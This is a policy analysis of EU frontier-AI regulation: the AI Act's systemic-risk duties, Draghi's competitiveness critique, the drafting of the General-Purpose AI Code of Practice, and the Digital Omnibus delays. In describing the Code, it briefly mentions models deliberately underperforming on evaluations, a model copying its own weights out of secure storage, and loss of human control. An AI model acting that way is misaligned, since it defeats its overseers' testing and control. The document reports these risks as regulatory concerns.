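# Does the EU's post-Draghi competitiveness push leave room for restricting frontier AI?

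## What Draghi said about AI rules, and what EU law already requires of frontier models

The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 or the AI Act, came into force on 1 August 2024. The next month Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, published *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a study of why Europe's economy was losing ground to those of the United States and China. Draghi blamed part of the lag in technology on regulation, and used the AI Act as an example. The study has no legal force, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, calls it Draghi's "personal vision" on its web page about the study. But the Commission had asked for it, took many of its recommendations into its political guidelines, and in January 2025 based a five-year economic plan on its analysis. The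 Commission has since pursued a "simplification agenda" to cut the administrative cost of EU law, including digital law.

Whether that agenda leaves room for restricting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, depends on what one means by restricting. The Commission can enforce the duties that the AI Act already places on developers of these models, up to having a model withdrawn from the European market, if it has the staff and the willingness to act. The EU would need new legislation to adopt a limit that its law does not yet contain, such as a cap on the computing power used in training or a ban on superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the dispute over Draghi and AI is instead about when the rules for AI in areas such as hiring, health care and critical infrastructure should take effect. The EU can postpone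 those rules without changing the duties of frontier developers.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

The AI Act has separate rules for uses of AI and for general-purpose models. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is used in a listed sensitive area such as hiring, or is a safety component of a regulated product, regardless of the size of the company or model. A ten-person company selling software that ranks job applicants falls under the high-risk rules even if its model could run on a laptop. In its 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission summarized the requirements for high-risk systems as data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Under Article 113, as since amended, these requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

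The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever people later do with it. The Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Critics found this definition vague, as Technology's Legal Edge noted in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission's guidelines narrowed it, partly by setting a training threshold of at least 10^23 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, mainly documentation, but only providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heavier ones. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and affects the EU market through the model's reach or through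 foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

How does a model get into that class? Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the test is "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to adjust the model afterwards. Take 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

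6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is more than three and a half times the threshold. A model trained on the same data would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the 10^23 mark at about 1.1 billion.

Compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, so the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set. The Commission must also raise or lower the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It does so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole law.

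Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. Providers may show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, but those that don't must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

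The Commission's enforcement powers escalate. Under Article 91 it can request documents and information. Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation, and access can extend to the source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask the provider for mitigation where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

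Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a requested measure, refuses access or supplies misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

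Under Article 113 of the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the chapter setting duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the article on fines did not apply until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's other enforcement powers also began. The Commission played down the change in a note titled *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It called its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the tool of first choice and reserved its formal powers for cases where dialogue fails.

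The European Commission has confirmed that these rules bind any provider that places models on the EU market, wherever it is based. They do not cover a company that trains a very powerful model elsewhere and never offers it in the EU. The threshold triggers duties but does not prohibit anything, so a developer may train with 10^26 or 10^27 operations if it manages the risks. The EU can therefore already restrict a particular dangerous model, at least in its own market, but it has no general power to limit frontier development.

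### What Draghi wrote in 2024

Draghi discusses the AI Act in both parts of his study, the main argument (Part A) and the detailed proposals (Part B).

Part A of *The future of European competitiveness* discusses AI rules in its chapter on innovation, as one of the ways regulation holds back young technology companies. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. In Draghi's view, many of these laws take a precautionary approach, dictating business practices in advance to avert potential risks. The example given is the extra requirements for general-purpose models above a fixed level of computing power, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed".

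This sentence is the best starting point for anyone citing Draghi against frontier regulation, because in it Draghi singled out the compute threshold rather than the rules on hiring software or medical devices.

The example is weak, though, because a threshold meant to catch the most advanced models should catch some of them. A better objection would be that a fixed threshold will cover quite ordinary systems in a few years, but the Act addresses this by requiring the Commission to update the figure. The threshold is also a poor example of the burden on young companies. Draghi closed the passage by saying that only larger firms, often from outside the EU, can bear the costs of complying. Yet a page later, the same chapter gives an estimate that training a next-generation model could soon cost $1 billion, and $10 billion by the end of the decade. Few start-ups that can raise that much will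 fail because of the cost of safety testing, though this is less true of a firm whose model only just crosses the threshold. In September 2024, the duties were also still eleven months away, so Draghi was objecting to the design of the rules without any experience of their effects.

Draghi made a different complaint in Part B of *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). He called the ambitions of the AI Act and of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "commendable", but warned that their complexity and overlaps could keep European companies out of early AI innovation. He saw an "unavoidable trade-off" between lighter rules that promote investment and stronger advance safeguards for fundamental rights and product safety. The lighter rules were meant to spare EU companies a penalty "in the development and adoption of frontier AI" without lowering consumer standards.

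Draghi referred readers to the governance chapter for details of the overlap. That chapter has three case studies of burdensome law, on sustainability reporting, the GDPR, and the rules on waste and packaging, but none on the AI Act. The figures also concern data protection. They include compliance costs of up to €500,000 for small and medium-sized firms and up to €10 million for large organisations, and a finding that EU companies cut their data storage by 26% relative to comparable American ones. These figures may well justify reforming the GDPR, but they don't measure the cost of testing a frontier model for systemic risk.

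The remedies are also milder than the diagnosis. Draghi asked for:

- simplified rules, particularly for smaller firms, and uniform application of the GDPR across member states;
- the removal of overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act;
- harmonised "sandboxes", in which companies can try out AI under a regulator's eye;
- a fast review of the main AI laws at regular intervals, for instance every three years.

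Draghi's chapter on computing and AI does not propose raising the compute threshold or repealing the duties on systemic risk. A review every three years could even tighten the rules, since Draghi's reason for it was that technology quickly makes regulation obsolete, which can leave rules too weak as well as too strict.

The chapters on innovation, on computing and AI, and on simplifying rules hardly mention AI safety, and "safety" in them means product safety. Draghi did not discuss the misuse of models for weapons or cyberattacks, the loss of human control over AI, or systemic risk in the Act's sense. The closest he came was a passage on work, which cites a survey in which almost 70% of respondents favoured government restrictions on AI to protect jobs. He proposed training in response. The study alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the burdens of frontier duties outweigh their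 benefits, because Draghi identified a burden of the threshold but did not consider its purpose.

### The speech of September 2025, and 2026

A year later, Draghi took stock in a speech in Brussels on 16 September 2025 (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He named the GDPR first among the regulations that needed to change, saying it had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American ones. He then called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty". This time he assessed the Act stage by stage, and he judged the stages very differently.

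Draghi said the earliest rules, including the bans on certain practices, had "landed without major complications". For general-purpose models, he said that the codes of practice signed by most major developers, together with the Commission's guidelines, "have clarified responsibilities". He objected to the next stage, which covers high-risk systems in areas like critical infrastructure and health, and wanted the EU to pause it "until we better understand the drawbacks". Euronews (2025) reported that business leaders had gone further two months earlier, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act.

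In 2025, Draghi mildly praised the provision he had used as a bad example in 2024, and called for delaying the high-risk rules instead. People who cite him in support of pausing "the AI Act" omit this distinction.

In one further sentence, which does apply to frontier models, Draghi called for enforcement to work "ex post", after the fact, and to judge models by what they can do in practice and by their "demonstrated risks". Judging models by what they can do fits the Act easily, since Article 51 makes capabilities the real test and compute a presumption, and an evaluation under Article 92 assesses an actual model. But "demonstrated" is ambiguous. If tests before release can demonstrate a risk, regulators who follow Draghi's principle can still act in time. If it takes an incident, they act after the harm, which is too late for the worst cases the Act covers, large-scale damage to public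 health or security. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate possible risks beforehand. Draghi did not say which reading was right. The first is compatible with strict supervision of frontier models, while the second would severely weaken it.

In 2026 Draghi's emphasis moved from rules to growth and dependence. In a September *Financial Times* article, summarised in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Draghi*, he cited European Central Bank scenarios in which rapid adoption of AI adds 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and called widespread adoption perhaps the most promising way to revive Europe's economy. Radiocor reported that he also conceded that European laboratories cannot at present compete financially with American and Chinese ones, but saw Europe's strength in its data, such as decades of health records and the output of highly automated factories.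 The headline of Sky TG24's *Ai, il monito di Draghi* (2026) carried his warning that being cut off from AI would be "catastrophic" for the EU. A few weeks later he urged the EU to put €100 billion into developing AI, according to a brief item from the Russian agency ПРАЙМ, *Экс-глава ЕЦБ призвал Евросоюз направить 100 миллиардов евро на развитие ИИ* (2026).

### Does the diagnosis call for weaker frontier rules?

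Even if Draghi is right that Europe lags partly because of regulation, his argument supports loosening the EU's rules on frontier models only if those rules burden the firms Europe needs.

Judging by the number of models, the obligations for models with systemic risk fall mostly on companies outside the EU. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that only "a handful of companies" develop such models. In his 2025 speech, Draghi counted 40 large foundation models from the United States in the previous year, 15 from China and 3 from the EU, which makes the European share about one in twenty. Some of these models may not have crossed the compute threshold, but there is little reason to expect a larger European share among those that did.

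Draghi's own strategy supports the same conclusion. It centres on what he called vertical AI, meaning models for particular industries such as cars, energy, pharmaceuticals and robotics, which European manufacturers would train on their own data. Such models can be fairly small. Training one with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a sixteenth of the threshold. The high-risk rules are the ones that affect AI in a hospital or a power grid, which may be why Draghi wanted to pause those and left the others alone.

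Mistral is a counterexample. In 2024 Draghi named it and the German firm Aleph Alpha among the few companies building generative models in Europe, and said they needed large investment to become an alternative to the Americans. The EU is trying to produce more such companies. The think tank Bruegel (2024) described a plan to make EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, the core of a network of "AI factories" where start-ups would develop large general-purpose models. It noted that EuroHPC's budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 had not grown to match, though it could if governments listened to Draghi. If the plan works, more European firms will approach 10^25 operations. They will face duties whose cost does not shrink with company size, and fines that can take a larger share of a small firm's turnover. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, the €15 million ceiling equals 15%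 of turnover, five times the 3% ceiling for a very large company.

Proposed remedies differ. Draghi would exempt small and medium-sized firms from rules that only large companies can follow. The American think tank ITIF, in *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), objected to treating firms differently by size and argued that rules too onerous for small businesses should be dropped for large ones too. Applied to frontier models, that principle would free the biggest American developers from rules in order to help a few European ones, which would be an odd result for a policy meant to make Europe more competitive. The AI Act offers a narrower fix, since the Commission can raise the compute threshold as the state of the art advances and still designate any model below it that proves dangerous.

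*Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), published by the AI Now Institute, an American research institute, raises a more basic objection. It questions the competitiveness frame itself, which treats US firms' dominance in foundation models as a sign of Europe's deficiencies, and argues for an industrial policy that serves the public interest. Most of the case against the frontier duties disappears if Europe no longer aims to match American models. Draghi's 2026 remarks on European laboratories partly support that position, though the call for €100 billion suggests that he has not fully adopted it.

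Firms that build on other people's models far outnumber the developers, and the rules place little direct burden on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model take on a provider's obligations only in exceptional cases. The rules can still affect them indirectly. If a developer holds a model back from Europe because of the rules, or if the Commission has one withdrawn, every European company that had built on it loses access while its competitors abroad keep theirs. Draghi's argument from adoption therefore does not support every frontier rule. Testing, incident reporting and security requirements place little burden on European users and might make them more willing to rely on the models. Withdrawing a model, or imposing a new limit only in Europe, would hurt the adoption that Draghi now relies on for Europe's growth.

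## The fight over the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2025

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the duties for models with systemic risk in a few lines and leaves most practical questions open. Independent experts answered those questions in the Code of Practice, which they drafted between autumn 2024 and summer 2025. During those months the Commission was also taking up Draghi's diagnosis and promising companies simpler law, so the Code was the first test of whether the EU could write detailed frontier rules while prioritising competitiveness.

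### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office chose chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and put them in charge of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three wrote the rules for models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on governance. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336.

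The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first two drafts to 14 November and 19 December 2024. A third followed on 11 March 2025. The AI Act set 2 May as the deadline for the final text, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose AI began to apply.

### What a provider agrees to do

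The final chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, has ten commitments. A company whose model falls under the systemic-risk rules must first write a framework, a standing document that explains how it will manage those risks. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework includes a forecast of when the company's models will reach the next level of danger.

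Next, the company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, then test the model for each one it finds. Weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe, so the testers have to match the skills and tools of people likely to misuse the model, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The company then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

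The company compares the results with risk tiers it has defined in advance. For biological weapons, it might put a model that explains published methods in a lower tier, and one that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen in a higher tier. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin for errors. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards such as output filters or limited access, and assess the risk again.

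This is the strictest part of the Code, because it covers development as well as release and so can commit a company to stop training. But the company itself sets the risk tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code contains no numerical limit on risk. The company reports its reasoning to the AI Office, normally by the day of release, but doesn't need the Office's approval to go ahead.

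After release, the company has to report serious incidents, and the deadline runs from the day it learns of its model's involvement. It has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as to health or property.

### Which risks a provider must assess

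The first draft listed six types of systemic risk, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It included versions of the four that are now compulsory, plus the automation of AI research and large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved discrimination to an optional list, along with other risks to fundamental rights, such as loss of privacy.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, disputes the drafters' reasons for taking some risks to rights off the compulsory list. The drafters held that a systemic risk must arise from capabilities specific to the most advanced models, and that other laws deal better with the rest, an argument that resembles Draghi's complaint about overlapping digital laws. CDT answered that those other laws leave gaps. For example, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires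 risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a model developer without such a service doesn't have to do them. CDT also cited research in which larger language models could become more prejudiced against African-American English even as they understood it better. If so, some risks to rights grow with capability and, by the drafters' own test, should have stayed on the list.

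A group of organisations objected in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that the optional list also included risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

The protest that carried the most weight came from people who had negotiated the Act. Brando Benifei, Carme Artigas, Axel Voss and five others wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). Seven of the eight were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups, and Artigas had represented the member states' governments during Spain's presidency. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, dated the letter to 25 March. The signatories called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a Code to narrow what legislators had agreed in a law, and they wanted Virkkunen to reject any Code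 that did so.

Their legal argument was that the drafters had confused which models fall under the heavier duties with which risks providers must assess. They argued that a model's capabilities help decide the first, but that the provider of any model covered must assess every systemic risk it poses, including those to rights and democracy. Each side could quote part of the Act's definition, which limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models but also names fundamental rights. The third draft still required providers to assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the letter was not about those.

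Industry wanted the compulsory list to be even shorter. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed making the harmful manipulation category optional as well. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on the product built around a model, and that the Act already bans manipulative techniques.

The final text gave neither side all it wanted. Harmful manipulation remained on the list of risks that companies must assess. When they look for further risks, companies must also consider discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and abusive images. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, so a company may conclude that none of these risks to rights qualifies. Automated AI research no longer has a separate entry and is instead listed as one way people might lose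 control of AI.

### Outside evaluators, security and publication

The third draft required an independent outside assessment before release unless the model was sufficiently safe, which CDT welcomed as stronger than the second draft. Companies opposed the requirement. In May, a joint industry statement published by EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, counted mandatory third-party assessment among the requirements that went beyond the Act. It called for the final Code to "prioritize innovation, clarity, workability and simplification", the language of the Commission's own agenda.

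*Key Considerations* made the fuller case, arguing that a recital of the Act allows either internal or external testing, that qualified evaluators were scarce, and that no standards existed for judging them. It proposed encouraging external assessment only where a model posed additional risks, the company lacked expertise, and it could find qualified assessors. The shortage of evaluators was a real problem in 2025. But a company has an interest in passing its own model, and the largest developers would rarely have met the conditions for external assessment because they have the most expertise.

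The final text still requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A company can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or if the company searches early for an evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

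The final text favored companies more on other points. It dropped the third draft's requirement that they submit an assessment of each model's likely risks and planned safeguards four weeks after notifying the Commission, which would often have been before training had finished. The third draft also set a minimum security level from a scale by RAND, an American research institute, and pointed to higher levels. The final text lets each company define its own security goal, which must at least protect against a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. That minimum does not cover the intelligence services of hostile states, which may be the most likely to steal a frontier model.

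The public also lost some access to information. The second draft encouraged companies to publish their frameworks and model reports with redactions, but the third, as CDT noted, made publication the exception. The final text requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that model providers had privileged access to the drafters. The European Commission offered providers dedicated workshops on the third draft, but said only that the chairs planned to invite civil society to additional ones. The complaint is therefore a fair description of the process, but it explains less about the result, since the same companies failed to make outside evaluation voluntary. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative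 burden* reported that twelve digital industry associations still found the third draft insufficient. The consumer organisation BEUC, by contrast, praised the chairs' openness in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

### Pressure from Washington

The negotiators' letter came as American AI companies were lobbying more heavily and the Trump administration was applying pressure (Fortune, 2025). At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and had asked for international rules that would foster AI. The specific laws he criticised were the Digital Services Act and the GDPR. The third draft of the Code came out a month later. It made considering risks to rights optional and required companies to publish less, but it also made the requirements for outside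 assessment stricter.

Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose adopting the Code in its existing form. The Commission then missed the May deadline, and the final text was shorter, with ten safety commitments instead of 16. But the Code the Commission adopted kept compulsory risk assessment and outside evaluation, and the duties applied from 2 August as planned.

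President Trump aimed his tariff threats at foreign digital rules in general. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, he told officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines and regulations burdened American companies. On 25 August he threatened countries with "substantial" additional tariffs and limits on chip exports unless they removed such measures. By then companies had signed the Code, and the Commission did not reopen it.

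American and European companies were asking for many of the same changes as Washington, so the order of events can't show whose pressure had an effect. The co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the AI Act, Benifei and Michael McNamara, acknowledged both lobbying and geopolitics. They still judged that the final text balanced the concerns of industry and civil society, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

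### Who signed, and what has happened since

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Mistral had joined the call for a two-year pause of the AI Act only weeks before it signed, so even a company that wanted the Act delayed could accept detailed rules for frontier models.

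Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Article 55 still applies to Meta, but the company gives up an advantage of signing, which is that the European Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which was written for frontier models. It rejected the chapters that also apply to much smaller models, and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

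The final text is weaker than the drafts on fundamental rights, publication requirements and protecting models from the best-equipped thieves. It is about as strong on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the dangers most specific to frontier AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety and security chapter went far beyond what the industry was then doing. Pressure for competitiveness may have narrowed the Code, but most of what remained restricts frontier models.

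The chairs worried more about what would come next. They had written the safety chapter for five to 15 providers, but warned when it was published that hundreds of models could cross the compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, and expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

The Commission had not revised the Code by October 2026, but work on how to apply it continued. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discussed how companies might combine their forecasts of dangerous capabilities, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. To help companies decide who in the firm oversees, manages, monitors and audits systemic risk, the European Commission published a checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the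 EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

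## The Digital Omnibus: what was delayed and what was left in place

While the experts were finishing the Code, companies and governments were asking the Commission to postpone the AI Act. The Commission had given them an opening in its economic plan of January 2025, which set a target of cutting companies' administrative burden by at least 25%, and that of small and medium-sized firms by at least 35%. Its main tool is the "omnibus", a law that amends several existing laws at once. The EU had also just postponed sustainability rules it had already adopted, a precedent that Out-Law News mentions in *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The postponement became known in Brussels as "stopping the clock".

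### What the companies asked for

In early July 2025, business leaders called for a two-year "clock-stop" in a letter to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and three other commissioners. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 signatories, four of them associations or initiatives. The other 46 are companies, which matches the number of executives in The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025).

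In the passages that Out-Law News quoted, the signatories asked to pause both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the duties for general-purpose models due in August 2025. Their reasons were that guidelines and technical standards were unfinished and that the Commission had not yet published the Code of Practice.

Few of the signatories would have had to meet the frontier duties. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators, train general-purpose models. Most of the others, such as Lufthansa, Carrefour and the sugar producer Südzucker, are more likely to buy AI or build it into their products. No large American developer signed. But Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, had told the Commission in June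 that the August deadline for general-purpose AI left too little time.

On 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause or grace period, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported. Six days later the Commission published the Code, which removed the companies' best reason for delaying the general-purpose duties, and these took effect on schedule. The companies eventually got a delay of 12 to 16 months on the high-risk rules.

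### How governments lined up

All 27 governments had endorsed the AI Act in February 2024, but in June 2025 several began calling for a delay. Poland, which then chaired the Council of national ministers, raised the idea in Luxembourg that month. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's secretary of state for digital affairs, promoted a stop-the-clock mechanism for parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. But he told Politico that postponing enforcement for 12 months would be "in vain" if nothing was done in the meantime, as PYMNTS reported. Germany said it was "very open" to a longer timeline.

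Czechia's deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalirek, went further and suggested a two-year delay for everything not yet in force, which then included the duties for general-purpose models. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, resisted. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said, according to Andrews's account of the meeting.

Later that month Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, became the first head of government to call for a pause. Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025) reported that his office had confirmed he would raise it at that week's summit of EU leaders. VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out* quoted his complaint that the Act would take effect without common technical standards.

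By September the governments were discussing only the high-risk rules. More of them favoured a delay than opposed one (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries divided over potential AI Act pause*). Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Latvia were opposed, and Germany, France and Italy had not committed themselves. In October Denmark was pressing for a pause, with support from Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal (Stieffatre, *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*).

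France and Germany settled the matter politically at a summit in Berlin on 18 November, when the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, joined Germany in asking for a 12-month freeze on the high-risk duties (CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*). In remarks carried by Youboox, Le Hénanff argued that Europe could not risk hindering its companies' ability to innovate while the United States and China were leading the race. The two governments asked for half the delay that the companies wanted, and only for the high-risk rules.

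### The law and its dates

The Commission published the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) the next day. It proposed that the high-risk rules start only when standards and other support tools were in place, with a latest possible date for each group of systems (Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI*, 2025). Even governments that supported a pause found this too unpredictable. Some also asked what would happen if the amendments did not pass before August 2026 (Bertuzzi, *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*, 2025). The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

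The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, the Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, and the two reached a deal on 7 May (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The EU published the law on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

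The table compares the original dates with those in the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the original dates appear in Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025).

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
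| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes for testing AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on "nudifier" systems | none | 2 December 2026 |

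The official reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the standards they needed. A harmonised standard turns a broad requirement, such as robustness or human oversight, into specific procedures and tests, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply. Without one, each company has to work out what the Act requires and may get it wrong. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline and were aiming for the end of 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *European Parliament Votes on AI Act Reform as Ireland Leads Compliance Efforts*. In the preamble to the law, legislators also cited missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

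These were real problems, but public bodies had caused some of them. "It's our fault if we're not ready," said Caroline Stage Olsen, Denmark's digital minister, in October 2025. Stieffatre reported that CDT's European office had warned of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause led governments to delay appointing their authorities. The missing authorities then became one of the reasons for the pause. None of these problems applies to frontier models, because the AI Office supervises them and their developers have had the Code since July 2025.

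For some systems, the delay will last much longer than 16 months. The high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that first sells a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version after the rules take effect in December, without meeting the new requirements. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later date extends it to products released during the additional 16 months. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

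### What changed for frontier developers

Legislators did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which define models with systemic risk and set their providers' duties. They also left unchanged the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in Articles 88 to 94 and the fines in Article 101. In Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, they rewrote the points on prohibited practices and high-risk systems but not the one on general-purpose models. The systemic-risk duties and the date from which the Commission can enforce them therefore remain as they were. Enforcement still follows the timetable that the law firm King & Spalding (2025) described, starting in August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began, a year later than for new ones.

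The Omnibus does contain some smaller changes that affect general-purpose models:

- The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying EU law. It must assess whether a code covers the Act's duties and publish the result. Companies can still rely on a code that it finds adequate.
- Developers of any AI model may process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias.
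- A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. Authorities can now fine it if it does not.
- Developers of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 had four extra months to mark their output as artificial.

The Commission also keeps its power to change the compute threshold.

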